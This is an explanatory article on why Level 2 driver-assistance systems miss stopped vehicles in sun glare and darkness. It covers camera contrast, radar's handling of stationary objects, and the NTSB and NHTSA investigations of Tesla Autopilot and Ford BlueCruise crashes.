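# Why automated driving systems miss stopped vehicles and people at highway speed in sun glare and low contrast

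## How a car detects an obstacle, and what glare and dim light take away

Many cars on sale today can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on a highway, but the driver must keep watching the road. Since at least 2016, cars driving this way have occasionally hit stopped vehicles, or people standing near them, at highway speed without slowing down. Many of these crashes happened in low sun, at dusk or in the dark.

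In a simple example, a car is steering itself at 65 mph late in the afternoon, with the sun about ten degrees above the road ahead. Another car has broken down in the same lane, and from behind it appears as a dark shape on bright asphalt. The driver of the moving car has been looking at the navigation screen for several seconds. The car gives no warning and doesn't brake, and it hits the stopped car at 65 mph.

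There are several possible explanations for such a crash. Glare may have hidden the stopped car from the camera. The image may have been good enough, but the software had never learned to recognise a car that looked like that. Or the software may have detected something in the lane but been designed to ignore stationary objects at that speed. The driver was also responsible for catching this kind of failure, and either was not watching or received no warning. People who argue about these crashes often confuse these four explanations, although a better lens would fix only the first problem.

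### What the driver has handed over

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, which *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) describes. Level 0 offers warnings and momentary help at most, and Level 1 helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, called partial driving automation, the car handles both together, but the human has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Level 3 lets the human look away in limited conditions, so long as someone is there to respond to a request to take over. Level 4 needs no supervision within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and Level 5 would need none anywhere. Most of the crashes discussed here involve Level 2. Level 4 cars are driverless, so nobody is in the seat to make up for a missed obstacle.

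The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. According to its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the human at Level 2 remains responsible for detecting hazards and for noticing when the automation has failed. Noticing the failure is harder, because until the last few seconds a system that will not brake for a stopped car looks just like one that will.

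Two separate functions might have stopped the car in the scene above. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, and it handles speed control in partial driving automation. It brakes dozens of times in an hour of traffic. Automatic emergency braking brakes hard only when it predicts an imminent collision and the driver has done too little to avoid it. Engineers tune the two differently, so one may respond to an obstacle that the other does not.

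### From light to brakes

A camera lens projects the scene onto a sensor, a grid of a million or more light-sensitive cells (pixels), and each pixel turns the light that reaches it during the exposure into a number. A neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, then processes these numbers and outputs rectangles around the objects it detects, each with a label, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a probability. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* that in many current detectors a single network estimates both the positions of the rectangles and the probabilities of their labels.

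A single image shows little about movement, so tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame. It predicts where each object it is following should appear next, then matches new detections to those predictions. This gives each object a path and a speed, which the system uses to calculate the time to collision, the seconds left before impact if speeds and paths do not change. Planning software compares that time with its thresholds and sends a command to the brakes if the evidence for braking is strong enough. A detector that finds the stopped car in only one frame out of five has detected it, but gives the tracker very little data for estimating its path and speed.

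Radar has a similar chain of steps. It sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure the distance, direction and speed of whatever reflected them. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes how the processing starts from single points, groups points that seem to belong to one object, and tracks the groups over time. The paper calls a detection with no object behind it a false positive, and an object with no detection a false negative. A false positive can cause false braking, where the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there or not in the way, while a false negative can cause the crash in the scene above.

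At 65 mph, the system has to start responding to a stopped obstacle when it is still about 75 metres away, some 2.6 seconds before impact. A car at that speed covers 29 metres every second, and hard braking on a dry road slows it by about 7 metres per second every second. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 29² / (2 × 7), or about 60 metres. Allowing half a second for the software to confirm the object and for the brakes to take hold adds 15 metres. Cruise control normally brakes more gently, and at half the deceleration, braking alone takes 120 metres.

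A car 75 metres away fills only a small part of a camera image. For the glare tests in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024) used a camera with 1,936 pixels across and a wide-angle lens like those in dashcams. On that camera, a car 1.8 metres wide would span about 29 pixels at 75 metres, and a person beside it about 8. A narrower lens puts more pixels on each object but captures less of the scene.

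Traffic can shorten the distance further. The vehicle ahead may change lanes and reveal a stopped vehicle at short range, which test engineers call a cut-out. If this happens two seconds before the car would hit the stopped vehicle, 58 metres remain, and a car that responds without error after the same half-second still hits it at about 34 mph.

### Contrast, and the veil that glare lays over it

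To find those 29 pixels, a detector needs some difference between them and their surroundings. The usual measure is contrast:

C = (Lt − Lb) / Lb

Here Lt is the luminance of the target and Lb the luminance of its background, both in candelas per square metre (cd/m²), the unit for how bright a surface looks from a given direction. Suppose the shaded rear of the stopped car measures 500 cd/m² and the road behind it 1,000. The contrast is then −0.5, negative because the car is darker than the road.

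Now put the low sun in front of the camera. Some of its light scatters in the windscreen and the lens and lands all over the image. This stray light is veiling glare. Glanville, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling Solar Disability Glare Reflected from Modern Building Facades*, give the formula for what it does. The veil, Lv, adds to the target and to the background alike, so it cancels out above the line and stays below it:

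C' = (Lt − Lb) / (Lb + Lv)

A veil of 4,000 cd/m² cuts the contrast of the stopped car by four fifths, to −500 / 5,000, or −0.1, even though nothing on the road has changed.

A veil of that size is quite ordinary. For the human eye, Glanville and colleagues use a formula named after the lighting researcher Holladay, Lv = kE/θ². E is the light arriving at the eye in lux, θ is the angle in degrees between the light source and the line of sight, and k is about 10. If one assumes 40,000 lux from a low sun at ten degrees, the veil comes to 4,000 cd/m². The square in the formula is what makes low sun so much worse than high sun. At five degrees the same light would give a veil of 16,000 and a contrast of −0.03. (The sun also weakens as it sinks, so the real increase is smaller than that.)

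The car's contrast is close to the limit of what a person could see. Toet and Alferdinck (2013), in *Effects of high power illuminators on vision through windscreens and driving behavior*, put the threshold for small objects in daylight at a contrast of about 0.05. The car is above that threshold with the sun at ten degrees and below it at five. Glanville and colleagues use a threshold of 0.016 for backgrounds up to about 1,000 cd/m², by which the car would be just visible at both angles. The threshold depends on the object's size and the brightness behind it, so neither figure is enough to determine what a particular driver could see.

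A camera scatters light by its own rule, which engineers call its glare spread function. A perfect lens would send a point of light to a single pixel. In a real one, as Alam and colleagues describe it, the light at a distance of r pixels from that point follows

g(r) = p₁ δ(r) + p₂ exp(−p₃ r^p₄)

The first term is the sharp point. The second is a tail that fades with distance, and the four values of p come from measurements of lenses and cameras. The tail is faint but extremely long. A bright pixel in one corner of the image can add light in the opposite corner, so Alam and colleagues need a pattern twice the size of the image to simulate it. They also point out that cameras for automated vehicles tend to have simple lenses without anti-glare coatings, to reduce cost and size, so glare affects them more than it would a good photographic camera.

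Many forward cameras look through the windscreen, which can scatter light. Toet and Alferdinck shone a green warning laser at seven types of windscreen and measured the scattered light. New and used glass did not differ significantly, but a dried film of salt, like that left by winter roads, increased the scatter fourteenfold. A camera that copes with low sun in September may therefore fail in January if salt has dried on the windscreen, even with the same software and the sun at the same height.

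Unlike the eye, a camera system can subtract an even veil in software, because the difference of 500 cd/m² between car and road is still in the data. But it cannot subtract the noise that the veil adds. Light arrives as separate photons, and the random variation in their number grows with the square root of the count, so five times as much light means 2.2 times as much noise around the same difference. If the camera also cuts its exposure to a fifth to keep the picture from washing out, the stopped car stands out from the noise only a fifth as well as it did without the veil.

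### Saturation and dusk

Subtraction also stops working once a pixel saturates, meaning it has reached the maximum value it can record. More light doesn't change that value, so any detail in that part of the image is lost. A shorter exposure prevents saturation but leaves the dark parts of the scene with so little light that noise hides their detail. Lengthening the exposure to recover that detail saturates the bright parts again.

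A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between those limits, the brightest and darkest light it can record in one image. Camera engineers usually state it in decibels, as 20 × log₁₀ of the ratio, so 1,000 to 1 is 60 dB and a million to 1 is 120 dB. *Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021) lists the low sun of dusk and dawn as an obvious example of a scene with a wide range. In the example above, if the 40,000 lux comes from a disc half a degree across, the disc has a luminance of roughly 600 million cd/m², while the shaded car has 500 cd/m². The ratio is about 1.2 million to 1, or a little over 120 dB.

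One remedy is to take several exposures and merge them. *Design of low-cost, compact and weather-proof whole sky imagers for high-dynamic-range captures* (2017) describes a camera for photographing clouds with the sun in the frame. A single exposure left many pixels saturated, and merging three widened the recorded range from 8 bits to 15, or roughly from 48 dB to 90. This works for clouds because they move slowly. Christianson, Greenhouse and colleagues (2009), in *Methods to Address Headlight Glare*, tried to measure oncoming headlights at night with what they considered the most advanced imaging light meter on the market. It also had to combine several exposures, some of them very long, so it worked only when nothing moved. Sensors in cars now merge exposures much faster, but a car at 65 mph still moves 29 centimetres in a hundredth of a second.

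Dusk makes the image noisier but doesn't add a veil of light as glare does. If the light on the whole scene falls to a hundredth, the car's luminance is 5 cd/m² and the road's is 10, so the contrast is still −0.5. But each pixel collects a hundredth of the photons, so the random variation is ten times as large relative to the signal, and the sensor's own electronic noise, negligible in daylight, begins to matter. A longer exposure gathers more photons but also blurs the image. The blur mostly affects things at the roadside, because an object straight ahead hardly shifts in the image as the camera approaches it.

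Glare and dusk therefore need nearly opposite fixes. A lens hood blocks stray light when the sun is just outside the frame, but it doesn't help at dusk. Headlights and a more sensitive sensor help at dusk, but a more sensitive sensor saturates sooner in the sun. Oncoming headlights on an unlit road create both problems at once, because the camera receives too little light from the stopped car and too much stray light from everything else.

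### What the software has learned to recognise

Even if the 29 pixels are a little darker than the road and the noise is tolerable, the network still has to label them as a car, and it can do that only by their likeness to examples from its training. Training-data coverage is how well those examples represent the conditions in which the network will be used. Alam and colleagues observe that the networks in use were trained mostly on pictures taken in normal conditions and perform worse when there is significant glare. An image unlike those in training is an out-of-distribution input, and the network's learned behaviour may not hold for it. Such an image need not look odd to a person. A network trained on upright lorries may give a lorry lying on its side a low score, or no box at all, even on a clear day when anyone could recognise it. A missed obstacle in low sun therefore does not prove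 that glare hid it from the camera. If people can easily pick out the stopped car in the recorded image, the sensor captured the information and the fault lies in a later stage of processing.

### Why radar does not simply fill the gap

These lighting problems don't affect radar. In a table, Zhang and colleagues rate how badly different conditions disturb each sensor, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (severe). They give strong light a 5 for cameras and a 0 for radar. A stopped car is also a large metal object that returns a strong echo, so radar would seem able to detect it even in glare or dim light.

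The difficulty comes from the thing radar does best. An echo from an object that is getting closer comes back at a slightly higher frequency, an effect named after the physicist Doppler, and from this shift radar measures speed directly. That makes moving traffic easy to pick out. For anything that stands still, however, the measured speed is only the car's own speed seen from a certain angle. Fang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RaMOD*, write it as

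v = −v_ego × cos θ

where v_ego is the speed of the car carrying the radar and θ is the angle between its direction of travel and the object. Parked vehicles, guardrails and buildings all obey this one formula.

Radar can barely distinguish a stopped car from a roadside barrier or an overhead sign by closing speed alone. For a car travelling at 29 m/s, the closing speed is 29 m/s for a stopped car directly ahead, 28.98 m/s for a barrier 100 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, and 28.96 m/s for a sign 100 metres ahead and 5 metres above the radar.

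RaMOD, a research system for finding moving road users, suppresses this band of speeds. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some moving road users along with the guardrails, mainly those ahead who are travelling the same way much more slowly. The trade-off is acceptable for their system because it does not have to brake for parked cars. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021), a study of spurious echoes, leaves out stationary detections for a different reason. When there is nothing where an echo seems to come from, nobody can tell whether the echo is spurious or a reflection from the ground.

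Radar could use height to tell a stopped car from an overhead sign, but most car radars measure height poorly. Scholtes and Eckstein explain that the beam covers only a small vertical angle, which makes it hard to tell whether an object stands on the road or hangs above it with room to drive underneath. A car that brakes to a halt in full view is easier to identify because the tracker has already followed it as a moving vehicle. The tracker has no such history for a car that was already stopped when it came into range.

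### Missed obstacles against false braking

If designers made the car brake for every strong stationary echo in its path, it would also brake for bridges. In one set of road data that Scholtes and Eckstein cite, from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, overhead structures set off two of the ten emergency-braking events in which the human driver did not intervene. Ten events are too few to estimate a rate, but Tesla owners in a survey they also cite reported the same problem. A car that brakes hard on a clear highway can be hit from behind, and a driver whose car has done this a few times may well switch the system off.

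It is hard to avoid both false braking and missed obstacles because harmless objects far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a car passes 100 signs, bridges and barriers in an hour of highway driving and meets a stopped vehicle in its own lane once in 1,000 hours. It then passes 100,000 harmless objects for each dangerous one, so a system that misjudges only one harmless object in 10,000 will still brake falsely ten times for every time it has a real reason to. Engineers can reduce false braking by raising the confidence the system needs before it acts, but each increase makes it more likely to miss a real stopped car. Errors are also more common at long range, where a fast-moving car needs to detect obstacles. Some makers go further and rule out a response altogether. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator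 NHTSA, reports that Ford designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary objects at 62 mph and above.

Better sensors can ease the trade-off, and so can requiring two sensors to agree. Sensor fusion combines the detections of cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into one estimate of what is ahead. A camera can usually distinguish a bridge from a car, and radar can measure how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching, so each can make up for many of the other's mistakes. But the NTSB notes that, because bridges and overpasses produce false detections, manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle when only radar detects it. Low sun doesn't weaken the radar echo from a stopped car, but its glare can keep the camera from confirming that the car is there, so the system may brake late or not at all. The driver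 might still step in if warned in time, which depends on degradation detection, software that checks whether the camera images are still clear enough and alerts the driver if they are not.

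## Tesla Autopilot, 2016 to 2024: crossing trucks and parked emergency vehicles

Between 2016 and 2024, US investigators looked into nearly a thousand crashes in which the driver was reportedly using Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control, which Tesla calls Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's automatic emergency braking works whether Autopilot is on or off. The cars that crashed in Williston, Delray Beach and Culver City all had a forward camera and radar, and their emergency braking acted only when both detected the same obstacle.

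### Williston, Florida, May 2016

On a Saturday afternoon, a 2015 Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the semitrailer at 74 mph and went underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man travelling alone.

The collision happened at 4:36 p.m. in clear weather, with the sun high and behind the car, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). A witness driving behind the truck told investigators that glare was not a problem. The road was straight, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of a separate investigation (PE16-007), gives a figure of at least seven seconds.

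The car's data contain no sign that it detected the truck, either as a moving vehicle or as a stationary object. Cruise control had registered no vehicle ahead for the last minute and 35 seconds. The car gave no collision warning, and neither it nor the driver braked. The driver's last action had been to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph almost two minutes earlier. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car had sensed his hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

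The NTSB concluded that the truck driver had failed to yield and that the Tesla's driver, relying too heavily on the automation, had not been paying attention. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. Tesla's manual reserved Autosteer for highways with entrance and exit ramps, but Autopilot also worked on US-27A, which has ordinary junctions.

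### Was it white on white?

The popular explanation of this crash is that the camera "could not see white on white", meaning it could not distinguish a pale trailer from a bright sky. That would be a loss of contrast without glare.

It is a reasonable guess, but nobody can check how the trailer looked against the sky. Investigators recovered images from the car's memory card, but none related to the crash.

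NHTSA found a more basic obstacle. Mobileye's EyeQ3, the chip that processed the camera images, relied on a large collection of pictures of vehicles seen from behind, in which the side of a trailer would not have counted as a true target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the Tesla. A truck crossing at right angles moves neither towards the car nor away from it, so radar can easily discount it as a stationary object. Emergency braking required both sensors to agree, so even a perfectly exposed image of the trailer would probably not have triggered it.

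Other makers' cars had the same limitation. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking, up to the 2016 model year, was meant to brake for crossing vehicles. The systems were designed to prevent rear-end collisions. An NHTSA-sponsored research project that reported in 2011 had tested crossing targets and found that no system could respond to them reliably. The test cars usually recognised the target very late or not at all, and the researchers worried that a system sensitive enough to detect it would also brake when there was no danger.

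After the Williston crash, NHTSA tested a Tesla Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy car crossing in front of it. They failed even though the dummy was not a white trailer against a bright sky, which is fairly strong evidence that the trailer's colour was not the main problem in the crash.

The popular explanation, poor contrast, may be partly right. According to the NTSB, when cruise control was on, the Model S could also brake for an object in its path that its camera had detected but could not classify, provided the radar had detected it too. The car would therefore have had some chance of braking if the camera had detected the trailer without classifying it, but poor contrast may have kept the camera from detecting it at all.

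NHTSA closed preliminary evaluation PE16-007 in January 2017 without finding a defect in the 43,781 cars it covered. The agency judged that the systems had performed as designed, and that they were not designed to brake for a crossing truck.

### Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019

Nearly three years after the Williston crash, a similar crash happened in the dark, which suggests that a bright sky was not essential to the first one. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a 2018 Tesla Model 3 going south on US 441 at 69 mph, in a 55 mph zone, at 6:17 a.m. Sunrise was 27 minutes away and the road had no street lighting, though the sky had a little light. A truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign but didn't stop, and crossed in front of the car at about 11 mph. The Tesla went under the trailer without braking,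 and its driver died.

This time the car had recorded video of the last six seconds, and the truck is visible in it. Tesla told investigators that the vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and that camera detections never matched the radar data. Darkness or the unfamiliar side view of a trailer could have caused this, and the NTSB did not try to separate the two possible causes. Better tracking might not have prevented the crash, since Tesla said it had not designed the collision warning and emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

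A system that reacts only to things already in its lane would also have had very little time. The car struck the trailer just behind its middle, about 13 metres back from the truck's nose. At 11 mph a truck covers that distance in 2.6 seconds, so the car was some 80 metres away when the truck's nose reached its path. Hard braking from 69 mph takes about 83 metres, including a half-second delay. To stop in time, the car would have had to predict that the truck would keep going and start braking slightly before it was in the way. Human drivers make such predictions all the time, but software that made them too readily would brake for every truck that rolled up to a junction. Braking a second late would still have made the impact much slower.

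The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to act. The Tesla's driver had switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. He got no reminder because, at 69 mph, Autopilot waited about 25 seconds, or nearly half a mile, before giving the first one.

As at Williston, the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. This time it also listed two contributing factors: Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable roads, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers set such limits. The five miles of US 441 around the crash site had 34 side roads and driveways.

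Crashes with crossing trucks continued in later models. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, in which a 2023 Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

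### Culver City, California, January 2018

On the morning of January 22, 2018, a fire engine was parked diagonally across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, with its emergency lights on, while its crew dealt with an earlier collision. A 2014 Tesla Model S on Autopilot approached in heavy traffic behind a large SUV or pickup. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the vehicle ahead moved to the right and revealed the fire engine three to four seconds before the crash, in a typical cut-out.

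The Tesla was traveling at 21 mph. Its driver had set the cruise speed to 80 mph, so the car accelerated when it detected no vehicle ahead. It detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning. Emergency braking did not activate. The car hit the fire engine at 31 mph, but nobody was hurt.

This is the only one of the three crashes that did not happen at highway speed, so it helps in judging how much the lack of time mattered. The car covered about 35 metres in the last three seconds. Stopping from 21 mph takes about 11 metres, including half a second to react, so the car had three times the distance it needed. It would have stopped easily if it had recognised the fire engine within the first second or so.

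The reason it didn't is unclear. Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent classification, and a fire engine parked at an angle looks different from the rear of a car. Tesla's manual also warned that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle after the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane, especially above 50 mph, but this car was traveling at under 25 mph. Investigators had no data from the camera.

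Nobody seems to have examined whether low sun contributed to the crash, and the NTSB brief doesn't discuss the light. At 8:40 a.m. in late January, the sun over Los Angeles is about 17 degrees above the south-eastern horizon, so on a clear day a southbound driver would have had it ahead and to the left. Glare at that height is much weaker than at five or ten degrees, but it can't be ruled out as a factor.

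The driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and that he never saw the fire engine. He used Autopilot for 29 minutes of the trip, and the car sensed his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time. In slow traffic, the software then in use allowed ten minutes between reminders to hold the wheel. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, a design that permitted both, and his use of the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

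### Sixteen crashes at emergency scenes

More crashes like the one in Culver City followed, and in August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE21-020. It began with eleven collisions, reported since January 2018, in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles at the scene of an earlier accident. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that the agency added six crashes it learned about later, some of which involved road-maintenance trucks, and removed one, in Laguna Beach, because the parked vehicle had been out of traffic with no lights on. That left sixteen, all on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Autopilot was meant for.

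In most of the sixteen crashes, the car sounded a collision warning just before impact, and emergency braking came on in about half. So these cars, unlike the ones at Williston and Delray Beach, often detected the obstacle, but too late. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 65 mph, a car travels more than 230 metres in that time, about three times its stopping distance.

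NHTSA had detailed data for eleven of the crashes. Most of these drivers were keeping a little weight on the steering wheel, as the car required, which surprised people who had assumed that they were ignoring the warnings. In all eleven crashes the car registered hands on the wheel in the lead-up to the impact, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. Nine of the cars showed no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before the collision, and four showed none during that spell of Autopilot use.

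In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla about software updates intended to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light. If the software recognises flashing lights, they can help it identify a hazard it would otherwise miss. But at night their glare affects some camera frames and not others, so a detector could find the parked vehicle, lose it and find it again several times a second. NHTSA's published findings on the crashes don't attribute any of them to this effect.

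NHTSA also reviewed 191 other Autopilot crashes, chosen because they had enough data and resembled wider patterns in the reports. It discarded 85 because another driver or some other external factor had caused the crash, or because the evidence was inconclusive. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was that the driver responded too little or too late. In about a quarter, the driver had been using Autopilot in conditions where Tesla's manual warned of limitations, such as on roads with junctions or in rain, snow or ice. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002.

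### How long the hazards were in view

NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed investigation EA22-002 in April 2024. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency excluded 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not on, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. In 145 of the remaining 467, the car left the road after losing grip, and in 111 the driver unintentionally switched off Autosteer. The other 211 are relevant here because the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. These crashes caused 14 deaths.

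For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before impact. In more than half, the time was at least five seconds: ten seconds or more in 19 crashes and five to ten seconds in 40. It was two to five seconds in 42 crashes and less than two seconds in 8. In a partly overlapping set of 135 crashes, 82 per cent of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

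In March 2023, a 2022 Model Y travelling at highway speed in North Carolina struck and seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child and could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

These figures are about drivers, but they also help show whether the cameras failed, because NHTSA's analysts worked partly from the cars' own video. Where the analysts could see the hazard in that video five seconds before the crash, the fault was probably in the recognition software or the braking rules rather than the camera. This inference is limited because the analysts knew that a crash was coming and where to look, and the stored video may differ from the frames that the network processed. NHTSA also didn't sort the crashes by lighting, so its totals don't show how many happened in low sun or in the dark.

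The number of cases doesn't show how often cars using Autopilot crash, because NHTSA learned of them from complaints, press reports and manufacturers' own filings. Tesla doesn't learn of every crash, because its cars mostly report those in which an airbag or a similar device deploys. Airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record.

### Tesla's reply, and how investigators answered it

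Tesla maintained throughout that the driver is responsible. After the Culver City crash, Fortune (2019) quoted a company statement that Autopilot repeatedly reminds drivers to stay attentive and locks out those who ignore the warnings, and that Tesla's quarterly data showed drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance. Tesla argued to the NTSB that limits on where a system may operate don't apply at Level 2, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It considered Autopilot safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver remained attentive.

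There is something to this. The definition of Level 2 does make the driver responsible for watching the road, and Tesla had put its warnings in the manual and on the screen. In 2017 NHTSA largely agreed. It wrote that drivers should never wait for automatic braking when they see a collision coming, and it calculated from Tesla's data that airbag crashes per mile had fallen by almost 40 per cent after the company installed Autosteer. (That comparison covered all the miles the cars drove, with Autopilot on or off, so it couldn't isolate the effect of Autopilot itself.)

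In its Delray Beach report, the NTSB noted that its own investigations and outside research had found drivers to be poor at monitoring automation for long periods. It had already objected in the Williston report to the way Tesla checked on drivers, because a driver can have a hand on the wheel without looking at the road. In 2017 it had asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to monitor drivers more effectively and to restrict their systems to the conditions they were built for. The NTSB reasoned that a car with data on its location and the type of road can keep the system from switching on where there is cross traffic. The other five manufacturers replied. Tesla sent the NTSB a diagram of its revised reminder timings but never formally responded to either recommendation.

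NHTSA was slower to change its mind, perhaps partly because the evidence changed. Most of the Autopilot crashes it examined for PE16-007 had developed in under three seconds, and it regarded a lapse of seven seconds or more, like the one at Williston, as uncommon, though foreseeable. In more than half of the measurable crashes in the later and much larger set, the driver had five seconds or longer to react, which is harder to attribute to a few careless people.

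By 2022 NHTSA was arguing that misuse by a driver doesn't rule out a defect in the car, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. In its final comparison with other makers, in 2024, NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate almost anywhere. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver adjust the steering by hand and resumed afterwards, whereas Autosteer resisted and then switched itself off, which the agency thought discouraged people from taking part in the driving. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", which it said invites drivers to trust the system too much.

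### The recall, and whether it worked

On December 12, 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled just over two million cars, every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. Tesla conceded in the recall notice that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA went further when it closed EA22-002 the following April, describing a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

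NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy, which was a software update. Tesla enlarged the attention warnings on the Model 3 and Model Y and moved them higher on the screen. It made driver monitoring stricter just after Autopilot is switched on, and also as the car approaches traffic controls away from highways. Drivers whom the system repeatedly cuts off for inattention now lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting that cancels cruise control when the driver overrides the steering, so that the car slows noticeably and the driver doesn't mistakenly believe it is still steering itself.

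All five parts of the update concern the driver, and none changes what the car can detect or what it will brake for. A Tesla with the update may therefore be just as likely to miss a crossing trailer, and the benefit depends on the driver looking up. The stricter monitoring near traffic controls would probably not have helped at Williston or Delray Beach, because both Teslas were on main roads where they had no signal or stop sign.

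On the day NHTSA closed EA22-002, it opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. Its reasons, given in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), included 20 crashes in updated cars, nine of them frontal, and the results of preliminary tests. In the tests, NHTSA obscured the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The agency was also concerned that owners had to turn on the optional setting themselves and could turn it off, even while driving.

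By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). As of December 2026, NHTSA had not closed its inquiry into the update's effectiveness, as far as the public record shows.

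## Ford BlueCruise, 2024: two night collisions with stationary cars

After the crash at Williston, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to monitor drivers better and to keep their systems off unsuitable roads. Ford did not sell partial driving automation at the time, but when it introduced BlueCruise in 2021 it did both. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on limited-access highways that Ford has approved, and a camera on the steering column tracks where they are looking.

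In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph while BlueCruise was driving hands-free. The crashes happened eight days apart, both at night, and killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

Both cars were 2022 models with the same equipment. Each had a forward-facing camera at the top of the windscreen, a forward-facing mid-range radar in the front bumper, and short-range radars at the four corners. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars.

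### The speed above which cruise control ignores stopped cars

Ford designed BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at highway speed. NHTSA gives the cut-off as 62 mph and above, while the NTSB gives it as above 65 mph, and neither agency explains the difference. Both Fords were travelling faster than 65 mph.

A vehicle counts as stationary under this rule only if the car's sensors have never detected it moving. The rule therefore applies to the back of a traffic jam that had already stopped when it came into sensor range, but not to a vehicle that the sensors detected moving before it stopped.

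Ford's rule is meant to prevent false braking. At high speed, cruise control has to react to a stopped car from far away, and Ford told the NTSB that the chance of choosing the wrong target rises with distance. Ford also worried about how sudden braking for a sign or an overpass would affect surrounding traffic. It believes its handling of this risk is consistent with the rest of the industry.

The rule would be easier to defend if emergency braking could reliably stop the car instead. According to the owner's manual, emergency braking can detect moving or stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, and pedestrians and cyclists up to 50 mph. The manual also warns that detection may be poor at night, particularly for vehicles without tail lights. But Ford representatives told investigators that they would not expect the current generation of camera-and-radar systems to detect a stationary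 vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed in the dark.

Hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph. Between the cut-off and 80 mph, a driver at night could take their hands off the wheel even though cruise control would not respond to a stopped vehicle and emergency braking probably would not either. The manual described cruise control as "not a crash warning or avoidance system" but did not mention the cut-off.

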